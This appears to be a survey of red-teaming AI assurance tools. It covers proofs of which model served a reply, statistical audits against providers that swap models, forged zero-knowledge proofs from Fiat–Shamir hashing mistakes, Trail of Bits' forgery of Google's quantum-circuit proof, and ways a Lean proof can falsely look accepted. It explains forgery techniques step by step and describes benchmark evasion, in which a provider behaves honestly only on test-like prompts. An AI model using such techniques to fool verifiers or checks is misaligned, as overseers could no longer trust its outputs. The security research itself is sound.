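# Adversarial testing of AI assurance and verification tools

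## What these tools claim and what it means to break one

Assurance and verification tools for artificial intelligence are programs, devices and procedures that give outsiders grounds to believe a claim about an AI system, such as which model wrote a reply, what software a chip is running, whether a picture came from a generator, or how many tasks a model solved. Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means deliberately attacking a system. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes it as a way to measure and improve a system's safety and security. Red teams in AI usually attack models, but they can also attack the tools people rely on to judge claims about models. Many of these tools have never been tested this way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, surveyed how states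 could check one another's compliance with rules on AI and found that many of the technologies involved had not yet been built or stress-tested.

A company that pays for access to a large language model over the internet cannot tell from the text it receives which model answered, whether the provider compressed the model more than advertised, or whether the provider cut the answer short (Solberg, 2026, *Sable*). Providers have a financial motive to cheat. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a host that swaps a model with 405 billion parameters for one with 70 billion and keeps the difference in computing costs.

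A model's answers about its own identity are poor evidence of which model the customer is using. In a forum post titled *How can I know what model I'm actually using?*, a subscriber to a service that offers several models describes asking each of them for its most recent training data. The reply from one option labeled "Claude" disclaimed any knowledge of the 2024 US election but also gave the exact electoral vote. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* notes that an outside evaluator also cannot confirm that customers are getting the model it tested.

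Suppose the provider now attaches a file to every reply and tells the customer that the file proves which model wrote the reply. Two prototypes that produce such files appeared in November 2026: FlashProve, from Anthropic, and Sable, by Tomer Solberg of MoonMath.ai.

### The parts of a guarantee

The provider here is the *prover*, the party that makes a claim and supplies the evidence for it. The *verifier* is the program or person that accepts or rejects the evidence, in this case a program on the customer's computer. A signed receipt would also be a kind of evidence. But Song (2026), an independent researcher who presents a separate design in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that the signature comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

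Sable starts from a *commitment*, a short published value that fixes hidden data so that nobody can change them later unnoticed. Here the data are the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Sable derives the value from trees of hashes over the weights, so changing any weight changes the commitment. The provider claims that the model behind this commitment, given this prompt, these decoding settings and a random number from the customer, outputs exactly these words and stops where the settings require.

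*Soundness* means that the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a stated, tiny probability. For Sable, Solberg calculates this probability as 2^-103, on the idealised assumption that its hash function behaves like a random one. The figure applies to each attempt, so a cheater who evaluates the hash function 2^60 times succeeds with probability at most about 2^-43. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts an honest claim. Song's target is that an honest service fails to produce a proof for at most about one reply in a million, even when someone designs prompts to make it fail.

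A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic proof that someone did a computation correctly, which reveals nothing else about the computation's secret inputs. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, because each one reveals a small random part of the encoded weights. Solberg calculates that a client could reconstruct all of them from about 19,000 proofs, so he restricts the current version to models whose weights are already public.

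None of these properties means much without a *threat model*, the stated list of what an attacker may know, touch and do. In Sable the attacker is the server, which runs the prover and may put anything it likes into the file. What the attacker may not touch belongs to the *trusted base*, everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Solberg names three items:

- a registry that publishes the commitment and a digest of the model's other constants;
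- the customer's own conversion of text into tokens, the word fragments on which the model operates;
- the customer's random number.

Mishandling any of them creates a vulnerability. For instance, if the customer takes the digest from the server, the server can choose the tables that define the model's arithmetic. The verifier program and the hash function are also part of the trusted base.

Some parts of a trusted base are easy to overlook. Slides from the project behind the Lean proof checker (Lean, 2026) describe SampCert, a privacy library with more than 12,000 lines of machine-checked proof. A purpose-built extractor produces the deployed code without using Lean's compiler, so the code's guarantee depends on that extractor.

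### Four kinds of failure

A *forgery* is evidence that the verifier accepts even though the claim it supports is false. For example, the provider runs the small model but attaches a file that makes the customer's program report that the large model answered.

A *bypass* is an attack that gets past a tool without triggering its alarm. The attacker doesn't have to produce false evidence. For example, an auditor may have no proof file and can only compare a provider's replies statistically with what the advertised model would write. *API-TAIL* (2026) studies a provider that sends each request to a cheaper substitute with some fixed probability. When that probability is low, the provider still saves money, and the substitution is hard to detect because most replies are genuine. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes other bypasses, including benchmark evasion, in which the provider uses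 the genuine model whenever a prompt looks like a test.

Tools can also reject an honest claim. Making a statistical audit more sensitive reduces bypasses but increases false alarms. *API-TAIL* caps false alarms at 10% for every honest provider in its evaluation. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents another statistical audit and tests whether it wrongly flags a provider that keeps the model and only adjusts how randomly it picks words. The audit flagged a small adjustment 8% of the time, barely above its background rate of false alarms.

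In proof systems, the trouble comes from requiring an exact match. Sable proves a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, while providers normally run models in floating point, where rounding depends on the hardware and the order of operations. For one 32-billion-parameter model, Solberg found that the two versions disagreed about the most likely next token at 13.7% of positions. If those disagreements were independent, fewer than one in a thousand fifty-token replies would match throughout. A provider that honestly runs the advertised model in floating point therefore cannot prove it, and has to serve the whole-number version instead.

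That version can also fail, because on some inputs an intermediate value could leave its permitted range and the honest prover would have to abandon the proof. Solberg found no such input in 3.45 million tokens of real text and 160 deliberately awkward sequences, though he grants that someone who knows the weights might find one by searching. Song adds that if the failures depend on hidden values inside the model, an outsider who counts them over enough requests learns something about those values, which is a problem for providers who keep their weights secret.

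Finally, a valid proof can establish a weaker statement than the reader assumes. Song's design checks random samples of the computation and tolerates cheating below a published threshold. At the default threshold of one half, a provider can substitute just under half of the tokens in every reply and the verifier will always accept. Song acknowledges this and defends the default by arguing that realistic cheating affects most of the computation, as when a provider sends a whole request to a cheaper model. A threshold of one tenth would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, and 6.6 times the proving work. The default seems a reasonable tradeoff, but a customer who hears only that "the proof verified" would not guess how much cheating the check tolerates.

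Sable's requirement about where a reply stops guards against a similar gap. Without it, the first half of a correct answer would also count as correct, and a provider could truncate replies and still prove every one of them. No attack on the verifier would expose this flaw, because the verifier would be working as specified, so someone has to read the statement being proved to find it.

### Corrupting a proof and constructing a forgery

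Ordinary software tests measure completeness. They run an honest prover and check that the verifier accepts, so a verifier that accepted every file would pass them all.

The obvious next step is to damage a valid proof and check that the verifier rejects it. Solberg's test suite does this to every message of a proof in turn. Such tests catch a verifier that ignores part of its input, but they almost never produce a forgery. In the basic form of the protocol, the verifier sends random questions to the prover, who must answer them consistently. To avoid this exchange, the prover can derive each question by hashing everything in the file so far, a method called Fiat–Shamir. Changing one byte early in the file then changes all the later questions, and the old answers no longer fit them. The verifier therefore rejects the file even if it lacks some other check, whose absence a forger could exploit.

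A forger starts from a false claim and builds a complete file in which every answer fits. To do this, the forger must find something the verifier fails to check. In Sable, the candidates come from its arithmetic modulo the prime p = 2,130,706,433, which prevents the verifier from telling apart two numbers that differ by a multiple of p. If a quantity in the model can grow past p, a prover can put a wrong value in its place and still satisfy the equation. Sable therefore bounds the quantities in its equations. To test the bounds, Solberg built false proofs that exploit this wrap-around, and the verifier rejected them. For one of these proofs, he then removed the relevant bound from both prover and verifier, and the same proof passed. This showed that the bound, not an unrelated flaw in the file, had caused the rejection.

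Lookups leave a subtler opening. The prover must show that every value it looked up is in a fixed table, and the verifier checks this by comparing sums of fractions, with one term 1/(Z − a) for each value a, at a random point Z. An illegal value that occurs once makes the sums disagree. If it occurs exactly p times, its terms add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero because p counts as zero in this arithmetic, so the check misses it. Random damage to a valid proof would never produce this case, because p is about two billion. A sequence of 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, over three hundred times p, which would give a cheating prover ample room to repeat a value that often. Sable prevents this by splitting the lookups into batches of at most 2^30, about half of p.

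Fault injection falls somewhere in between. *Arguzz* (2025) applies it to zero-knowledge virtual machines, systems that run an ordinary program and output a proof that they ran it correctly. The tester introduces an error while the program is running and lets it spread through the rest of the record, so the prover builds its proof from a faulty computation. This method needs no prior idea of which check is missing, whereas Solberg's forgeries test only for the gaps he thought of. He also ran them on small models, one with only two layers.

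### Who attacks, and with what access

A tool's maker knows it best but has the least to gain from breaking it. Other attackers include auditors the maker hires, researchers who attack without pay, and bounty hunters, who are paid only if their attack works. For tools that might support international agreements, Baker and colleagues suggest that companies and intelligence agencies do the red teaming, or that the US standards institute NIST run a contest for it.

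AI systems are now used to find weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a reduced version of the AES cipher, though neither finding affects systems in use. Developers also use AI to check their own work. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes how the company Succinct had Claude restate and check in Lean the main theorems behind one of its zero-knowledge tools. The theorems rested on thirty pages of new arguments that had not yet been peer reviewed. Dalal considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not a substitute for peer review.

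An attacker's access to a tool matters as much as their skill. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the tool's inputs and outputs. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows the tool's full design and, where relevant, its code or weights. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) assumes a white-box attack by a prover who knows the source code and every equation the verifier will check. This assumption is hard to avoid for proofs of inference, because the party being checked runs the prover. Outside testers often have less access. For example, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* observes that the company Attestable published its system's speeds and proof sizes without naming the underlying proof system, which leaves an outsider little to attack.

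Some makers keep part of a tool secret on purpose. Bagad, Domb and colleagues write in *Provable Watermark Extraction* that the program for reading a hidden watermark out of an image has to stay private, because publishing it invites attacks.

An attacker's physical access to the machine matters most for an *attestation*, a chip's signed statement about the hardware and software it is running. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than a hundred researchers and engineers, cautions that the current technology requires trust in the chip's maker and gives limited protection against sophisticated attacks by someone with physical access.

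An *adaptive attacker* studies the defence and changes the attack in response. Song allows for a provider who sees where the random samples will fall, discards the attempt and tries again. Someone who cheats on half of the computation escapes one sample with probability one half, and escapes 105 samples with probability 2^-105. Even if the attacker makes 2^64 attempts, 105 samples keep the chance of success to about 2^-41.

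Much of this vocabulary carries over to tools that involve little or no cryptography. Lean, for instance, is the verifier for the proof that Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes, which Claude completed in about eleven days. What counts as a break depends on the claim, and for nine kinds of tool that makers or outsiders have attacked it comes to the following:

| Tool | Claim | What would break it |
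|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof systems | A program ran correctly and gave this output | An accepted proof of a run that never happened |
| Lean | This theorem follows from the axioms | An accepted proof of a false theorem |
| FlashProve | The model behind this commitment produced this output | An accepted proof for output from another model |
| Hardware attestation | This chip is running this software | A valid signature from a machine that is running something else |
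| Watermarks | This text or image came from this generator | A mark on something the generator never made, or generated material that the detector misses |
| Signed photographs | This camera took this picture and nobody has altered it | A valid signature on a fake |
| Benchmarks | The score counts tasks that the model solved | Points for unsolved tasks |
| Auditing games | Auditors can find a flaw that someone planted in a model | A planted flaw that survives the audit |
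| Safety classifiers | The filter stops harmful requests and replies | A harmful reply that the filter lets through |

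## Outsiders who forged zero-knowledge proofs

OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) explains how to forge proofs for six proof systems that shared a mistake in how they drew their random questions. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a forged proof that Google's own verifier accepted. The mistakes were in the program Google had chosen to prove, and the cryptography worked as intended.

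### How a virtual machine proves a run

Most of these targets are zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs), which prove that an ordinary program, called the *guest program*, ran correctly. Trail of Bits gives the example of a guest program that reads two secret numbers, adds them and publishes the sum. Someone who runs it on 2 and 3 gets a proof that the output was 5. A reader of the proof cannot tell whether the inputs were 2 and 3, 1 and 4, or even 6 and 4,294,967,295, which also give 5 because 32-bit addition wraps around.

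*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in SP1, the zkVM from Succinct that Google used. A compiler turns the guest program into instructions for RISC-V, a simple processor design. The prover runs the instructions and records the processor's state at every clock cycle in a very large table called the *execution trace*. Each instruction determines what the processor's registers must hold afterwards, so every row of an honest trace follows from the row before it, and equations between neighbouring rows express this dependence.

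The verifier checks the run without replaying it. In systems of this kind, the prover encodes the columns of the trace as polynomials and publishes commitments to them. The verifier then picks a random point, asks for the polynomials' values there, and checks the equations on those values. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so if the trace breaks a rule anywhere, the check fails at nearly every point the verifier might pick.

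SP1 cuts a long trace into shards of about four million (2^22) instructions and proves each one. It then proves that the shard proofs are valid, and repeats this until a single compressed proof remains. Finally, it wraps that proof in a Groth16 proof, which is short and, unlike SP1's intermediate proofs, hides the secret inputs. The verifier receives the Groth16 proof and the public output, and checks them against a *verification key*, a short value that identifies the compiled guest program.

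### Questions from a hash

All of this depends on the verifier choosing its random points after the prover has committed to the trace. In a live exchange, the verifier can wait for the commitment before sending the points. But the exchange convinces only the verifier who took part, because anyone who reads a saved copy can't rule out that the two sides agreed on the points beforehand. On a blockchain, as OtterSec notes, there is no live verifier to choose them.

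The Fiat–Shamir method removes the need for a live verifier by computing each random question, or *challenge*, from a hash of the conversation so far, called the *transcript*. The verifier later repeats the hashing on the finished file and gets the same challenges. Since nobody can predict the output of a good hash function, the prover cannot tailor a message to a challenge that depends on that message.

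This works only if the implementation puts every value that enters a check into the hash before the prover draws the challenge for that check.

A toy example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the verifier checks whether

a + r·c = b (modulo 97)

where r is the challenge and the prover supplies the other three numbers. If a and b differ, any fixed c satisfies the equation for at most one of the 97 possible values of r, so a cheating prover who has to commit to c first will probably fail. Now let a = 20 and b = 5, and suppose that the software has hashed a and b but not c, and that the hash gives r = 7. The cheater knows r and can simply solve for c. The equation becomes 7c = −15. Multiplying by 14 undoes the 7, because 7 × 14 = 98, which is 1 modulo 97. This gives c = −210, or 81 modulo 97. The verifier computes 20 + 7 × 81 = 587, which is 5 modulo 97, and accepts.

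If the hash had included c, each new value of c would have produced a new r, and the cheater could only have guessed. Guessing would still work with only 97 possible challenges, because the cheater can retry in private until one attempt passes, but real systems draw their challenges from far larger ranges.

The hash must also cover the claim itself, including the program's public input and output. Cryptographers call this version strong Fiat–Shamir. The forum post *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir* explains that it fixes the public values, so a malicious prover cannot change them after seeing the challenge.

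### Six systems with one mistake

OtterSec, a blockchain security firm, found that six systems broke the rule. Some of them don't hide everything about the computations they check, so they aren't fully zero-knowledge, but the attack is on soundness, which all six need.

| System | What the hash left out | What the forger solves | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | Claimed totals of polynomials | A few linear equations | September 2025 | 3 October 2025 |
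| Nexus | Each component's lookup total | A few linear equations | October 2025 | 24 October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | Public data, including the output | Equations with unknowns in the denominators | October 2025 | 31 October 2025 |
| Ceno | Totals for reads, writes and lookups | A quadratic equation | November 2025 | 5 March 2026 |
| Expander | The public input | Linear equations | November 2025 | 21 January 2026 |
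| Binius64 | Public inputs and outputs | One linear equation over hundreds of bits | December 2025 | 29 December 2025 |

Jolt, from the investment firm a16z, is the clearest case. It relies on *sumcheck*, a protocol for proving that a polynomial's values at all combinations of zeros and ones add up to a claimed total C. Adding the values directly would take exponentially long, so the prover and verifier eliminate one variable at a time. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial g in one variable, with g(0) + g(1) equal to the current claim. The verifier draws a random challenge r, and g(r) becomes the next claim. At the end, the verifier compares the last claim with the original polynomial's value at the point made up of all the challenges. The prover's commitment determines that value.

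To shorten its proofs, Jolt's prover leaves one coefficient out of each g, and the verifier fills it in from the current claim. If g is a straight line, the prover sends only g(0), and the verifier computes g(1) as C − g(0). The next claim is then

g(r) = (1 − 2r)·g(0) + r·C

This is the left side of the toy equation, with C in place of c. Jolt did not hash C before drawing the challenges, so a forger could run the protocol, collect the challenges, and then choose a total that made the final comparison succeed. With a single claim, sending both g(0) and g(1) would have prevented this, because both would have been hashed and together they fix C. Jolt combines several claims with random weights and uses some of them at more than one stage, so a forger has to solve a small system of equations.

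In Nexus, the error affected lookups. Nexus splits its checking among components for instructions, memory and registers. When the processor reads a value from memory, the memory component must hold a matching record. Each component reports a net total of its lookups, encoded as a sum of fractions, and the totals cancel if every read has a match. The verifier checked that the totals summed to zero and also used them when testing the trace at a random point. But it never hashed them, so a forger with an invalid trace could adjust the individual totals until the random test passed, while keeping their sum at zero.

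Forgery can also work when the missing values enter the checks in a more complicated way. In Scroll's Ceno, they appeared in one linear equation and in another that multiplied two unknowns together. Substituting the first into the second gives a quadratic equation, which the quadratic formula solves. Cairo-M, Expander and Binius64 omitted the public data. In Binius64, the forger had to satisfy only one 128-bit equation and could adjust hundreds of bits, so many false statements would typically pass.

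For its demonstration, OtterSec chose a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which was also used to show a bug in Lean. Under the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, so an accepted proof that someone knows such numbers must be a forgery. This is a better test than a false claim about an ordinary computation, where one might wonder whether the attacker had found an unusual but genuine run. OtterSec set up servers for Jolt and Nexus where readers could submit such a proof, and offered T-shirts to the first ten who succeeded. For the other four systems, it published the equations but set up no such challenge.

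Four of the teams fixed the bug within a week of the report. Ceno took about four months, and Expander took between seven and twelve weeks. OtterSec's post is dated 3 March 2026, two days before Ceno's fix, so the details may have been public before the repair. OtterSec lists a claimed bounty of "500k", with no currency given, as pending for the bug in Expander, a product of the company Polyhedra.

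OtterSec discusses the danger to blockchains, where a forged proof could, in its example, give someone a million dollars out of nothing. It does not say whether anyone uses the six systems for machine learning, but proofs about AI models use the same techniques. Solberg's Sable also takes its challenges from a hash and checks lookups with sums of fractions, so its verifier has to follow the same rule about what to hash and when.

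### Why the bug keeps coming back

The bug was already known before 2025. In April 2022, Jim Miller published the version in which the hash omits the public statement, under the name Frozen Heart. Each of OtterSec's six fixes took only a line or two of code, so it seems unlikely that the developers found the rule hard to understand. OtterSec looks for the causes in how people design and build these systems.

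Academic papers usually describe and prove secure the live version of a protocol, in which the prover sends a message and the verifier answers with a random number. This version has no hash, so the papers don't need to specify what goes into one. Whoever writes the code must work out the full list of values to hash, possibly without understanding the whole protocol. Modern systems also have layers maintained by different people, each of whom can assume that another layer has hashed a given value.

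Developers are also tempted to omit values that look safe to leave out, because every hash takes time. Some of these omissions are safe, but recognising them requires understanding every protocol involved.

Tests with an honest prover and random changes to a proof are unlikely to catch the mistake, so OtterSec recommends that auditors trace every value the prover controls and check that it enters the hash before the software draws the relevant challenge.

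Better software design prevents part of the problem. If the prover can send a value only by writing it to the transcript, the software can hash every message automatically. The proof system Halo2 works this way, and Binius64 has a similar design. But Binius64's verifier received the public inputs and outputs separately from the proof, so they were not hashed automatically. OtterSec found its six cases after looking at only a handful of systems, and it expects others to have the bug too.

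### A forgery with everything hashed

In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed how to prove false statements using GKR, a widely studied proof protocol, even when the software uses strong Fiat–Shamir. GKR checks a computation layer by layer, with a sumcheck for each layer. Ceno and Expander both use GKR, but OtterSec broke them through the ordinary ordering mistake.

*Attacks on Fiat-Shamir* lists three conditions that make the attack possible: people now use these proofs for arbitrary programs, GKR does not require a commitment to the execution trace, and the secret input is large enough to hold a commitment or a hash value. A program can therefore calculate the verifier's challenge while it runs and adapt its output accordingly. If the prover had to commit to the whole trace first, adapting the output would change the commitment and therefore the challenge.

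In a simplified version, a program outputs two numbers, y₀ and y₁, and the prover falsely claims that both are zero. The verifier draws r and checks whether (1 − r)·y₀ + r·y₁ is zero. For any fixed pair other than two zeros, at most one value of r passes. But a program that has calculated r can output y₀ = r and y₁ = r − 1, which makes the sum (1 − r)·r + r·(r − 1), and this is always zero. *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir* observes that the prover needs to be malicious only at the beginning, because it can answer every later question truthfully.

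Security proofs for Fiat–Shamir generally treat the hash function as a perfectly random function, an idealisation called the random oracle model. The trick is impossible in this model because a perfectly random function has no code for a program to include, but real hash functions do. Green (2025), in *How to prove false statements? (Part 2)*, warns that such idealised models can create confidence in schemes that are insecure in practice. Sable's figure of 2^-103 rests on the same idealisation, so it couldn't rule out an attack of this type, though this doesn't mean that the attack applies to Sable.

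Experts disagree about the practical danger. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) calls the result a glaring security issue for blockchains. The cryptographer Eylon Yogev told Quanta he believed someone could easily use the attack to steal money, and his colleague Ran Canetti suggested that cryptographers might need to revisit other things they think they have proven. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the paper exciting as theory but expects no practical attacks. He notes that researchers have known since 1986 that Fiat–Shamir fails in strange circumstances, and he considers the new ones slightly less strange but still highly contrived.

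Much of this disagreement seems to depend on who writes the program. The attack needs a program that computes the proof system's own hash and adjusts its output accordingly. A cheating prover can't add that code if the verifier insists on a fixed program that other people have read. The risk is more serious if provers may supply their own programs, and running a program beforehand wouldn't reveal it. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov show that for any program, one can build another that gives the same outputs but lets a cheater prove a false one. A customer who wants proof of a language model's reply is probably closer to the safer case, if someone other than the provider has checked the computation behind the published commitment.

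### Google's hidden circuit

Trail of Bits attacked a proof about quantum computing. In March 2026, researchers at Google and their coauthors published new estimates of what a quantum computer would need to break the elliptic curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin and many other systems. They withheld the quantum circuits behind the estimates and published zero-knowledge proofs instead. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* says this lets others verify the vulnerabilities without giving bad actors a roadmap.

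The proofs concern one subroutine, the addition of two points on the curve, which accounts for nearly all of the computing resources required. For the version with the fewest qubits, Google claimed to have a circuit with at most 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates and 17 million total operations that added points correctly on 9,024 test inputs. The number of qubits measures memory, while total operations and Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive on real quantum hardware, measure running time. A second version used fewer gates and more qubits.

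Google's guest program was a simulator for such circuits. It read the secret circuit, generated test inputs from a hash of it, simulated the circuit on them, counted the resources, and stopped with an error if an answer was wrong or a count exceeded its stated limit. Generating the inputs this way is an application of Fiat–Shamir, since any change to the circuit changes the inputs. Babbush and colleagues calculate that a circuit failing on more than 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with probability at most 0.99^9024, or about 2^-130.

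This calculation covers whether the answers are right, but it doesn't protect against an error in the code that counts the gates. Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits looked for an error in that code. A forger can feed the same guest program any secret circuit, so Ryan needed one that would make the program miscount the gates.

Programs in Rust, the language of the simulator, normally check that incoming data has the expected form. Google's programmers had switched off this check for the circuit, presumably to save time, because every extra instruction in a zkVM adds to the computation needed for the proof. The circuit file gives each operation a code from 0 to 17. The program used this code twice, first to decide which counter to increase and then which operation to perform. For each decision, the compiler had produced a table of addresses in the program, and the code selected an entry.

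Ryan found that a code above 17 could reach past the end of the first table into the second. The program then jumped directly to the instructions that perform a Toffoli gate, skipping the ones that count it. This behaviour can't be seen from the source code alone, so Ryan had to reverse-engineer the compiled program to find the right codes. For a small test circuit, a 64-qubit adder, the simulator confirmed that the circuit was correct and reported zero Toffoli gates.

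Ryan still needed a circuit that could add points on an elliptic curve, which turned out to be hard because every gate in a quantum circuit has to be reversible. A second bug removed this obstacle. A Toffoli gate flips a target qubit when two control qubits are both 1, and the simulator never checked that these were three different qubits. If one qubit takes all three roles, the gate always sets it to 0, which a reversible gate cannot do. Ryan could now build ordinary irreversible logic and present it as a quantum circuit.

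His first complete circuit reported 1,288 qubits, which beat one of Google's two versions but was 113 too many to beat the other. To save the rest, he combined two published forms of Euclid's algorithm so that numbers that grow during the calculation could use the space freed by numbers that shrink. The final proof compares with Google's as follows:

| | Google, fewest gates | Google, fewest qubits | Trail of Bits' forgery |
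|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |

Ryan's circuit actually performs 5,980,691 Toffoli gates, more than twice as many as either of Google's circuits, and no quantum computer could run it as written. A count of zero would probably have made an expert suspicious, but Google's unpatched verifier would have accepted any limit Ryan chose, including a believable one. The forged proof had the same verification key as Google's originals, so checking it would not have distinguished it from a real advance.

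SP1 had worked correctly, since Google's program had in fact run on Ryan's input and published those numbers. Even a complete formal verification of SP1 would not have prevented the forgery, because the errors were in the guest program. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs shift trust, in this case from the judgement of scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof systems. It also credits Google with publishing a well-documented simulator, without which Ryan could not have found the bugs.

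Google patched the program. The version of the paper dated 17 April 2026, the day Trail of Bits published its attack, has new proofs with a new verification key. In the acknowledgements, Babbush and colleagues thank Ryan for catching a bug that could be exploited to break the soundness of the earlier proof. They also state that the underlying circuits have not changed. Trail of Bits agrees that the forgery does not affect the scientific claims. The forgery does weaken the evidence for them, since an outsider could have produced the original proofs without any advance in quantum computing. The new proofs are better evidence, but they still depend on the patched simulator having no similar bug.

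More direct evidence came about two months after the original publication. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, reports that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, had published a method for building circuits that need similar resources and slightly fewer Toffoli gates. He derived it from Google's earlier papers. Other researchers can inspect his construction without relying on Google's simulator.

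Gidney, who coauthored Google's paper, no longer favors publishing a zero-knowledge proof in place of the research. He argues that announcing a secret solution draws attention to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists can make it easier to find. He would now publish the circuits openly.

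## Lean and the checking of proofs written by AI

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. AI laboratories now cite it as evidence that their models' mathematics is correct. Lean checks every step of a proof, whereas the verifiers in the previous section rely on random questions and allow a small chance of error. But as with Google's simulator, the checking can work perfectly while the surrounding software, or the statement someone chose to prove, misleads the reader.

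### From source file to blue ticks

Lean treats the statement of a theorem as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof as an expression of that type. A small program called the *kernel* checks a proof by confirming that the expression has that type.

People rarely write such expressions in full. A parser reads the source file, and programs called *tactics* help build the expression by searching for or assembling steps of the proof. Lean sends the expression to the kernel, stores the result in a compiled .olean file, and shows two blue ticks next to the theorem in the editor.

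This design keeps the trusted base small. An accidental bug in a tactic does no harm, because the kernel rejects the faulty expression. Lean's developers also chose simpler foundations than those of Rocq (formerly Coq), an older proof assistant. Rocq users periodically found contradictions caused by interactions between kernel features. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, during its release history.

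However, a Lean file can also contain *metaprograms*, which run while Lean builds the file. Anyone who builds a stranger's proof therefore runs any metaprograms it contains. Mathematicians use metaprograms to add notation and write new tactics, but a metaprogram can also read and write files on the user's computer, change what the word "theorem" does, or send an expression straight to the kernel.

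### Fermat's Last Theorem as evidence

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* argues for machine checking partly by citing the theorem's history. In the first year after a prize was announced in 1908, people produced 621 incorrect proofs. Andrew Wiles presented his proof in 1993, and two months into the checking a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him about a year to repair. AI models now produce proofs in much greater numbers, and Anthropic suggests formal proofs may be the only feasible way for mathematicians to keep up.

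Claude's proof of the theorem contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, over five times the size of Mathlib, the community library it builds on. Anthropic published it without comments, and according to the project's documentation, nobody has refereed it as mathematics. Confidence in the result therefore depends almost entirely on the checking.

During the run, a platform called Prove2Me marked a theorem "Proved" if its proof compiled separately, assuming that the theorems it relied on were true. Theorems that relied on each other in a circle could therefore all have passed. When Prove2Me marked the final theorem "Proved", one of the Claude agents told the team that the honest wording was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

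The team then recompiled everything as a single Lean project outside the platform. The build would have failed if the final theorem had used any axiom beyond Lean's standard three, or any *sorry*, the placeholder that Lean accepts for a missing proof. Next, the team ran Comparator, a tool that checks a proof against a trusted copy of the statement, and nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, with some small patches for speed. Both accepted the proof.

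The final statement is the easiest part to trust. Humans wrote it in one line, and the build also derives Mathlib's version of the theorem from it, so the final theorem would still mean the right thing even if Claude had defined an intermediate concept oddly. The intermediate results don't have this protection. The project's documentation warns against citing its versions of famous theorems, such as Ribet's, as formalizations of the general results, because Claude proved only the restricted forms it needed.

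Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize the same theorem, told Anthropic that such techniques would make it possible to rigorously check mathematics from language models, a process that is now led by humans and extremely costly. He also thinks we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. A few days after the announcement, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked that the news had drawn little attention.

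### How a false proof can look accepted

Lean's logic contains a statement called False, which should have no proof. Every other statement follows from it, so someone who can prove False can prove both Fermat's Last Theorem and its negation in one more line each. If the kernel accepts a proof of False that uses only the standard axioms, the kernel is unsound. Most other ways to make a false theorem look proven don't depend on the kernel being unsound.

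An author can add an axiom. If it is contradictory, any statement can be proved from it, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof. The blue ticks still appear, as they do when a theorem depends on an earlier one whose proof is a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` exposes both problems by listing every axiom a theorem relies on, and a careful reader checks that the list contains only `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`.

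A metaprogram can tamper with Lean's *environment*, its record of accepted definitions and theorems, and insert a theorem that the kernel has not checked. It can also corrupt the compiled files. The user then ends up with a false theorem marked as proven, even though the attack exploits no unsoundness in the kernel.

Lean's on-screen output can also mislead. Ordinary code outside the kernel produces the ticks and the axiom list, and new notation can make a familiar formula mean something else. *Adversarial inputs*, a guide to the trust questions around Lean, warns that a minimal checker will not stop declarations that are logically sound but designed to fool a human. For example, an attacker could redefine something deep in the dependencies, where no referee will look.

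Finally, a correct proof can establish the wrong statement. Someone who translates a Python program into Lean might prove that the translation behaves the same way as the original, but only on the assumption that the program terminates. That theorem is useless for determining whether the program terminates. Improving Lean's kernel would not help, because the kernel already checked the proof correctly.

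How much of this a user should worry about depends on who wrote the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the official guide, distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to trick the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

### A string that was both empty and full

Some proofs need long calculations, which the kernel does slowly. The tactic *native_decide* runs compiled code instead and adds the answer as an axiom. This adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base, along with every faster replacement that a programmer has supplied for a function.

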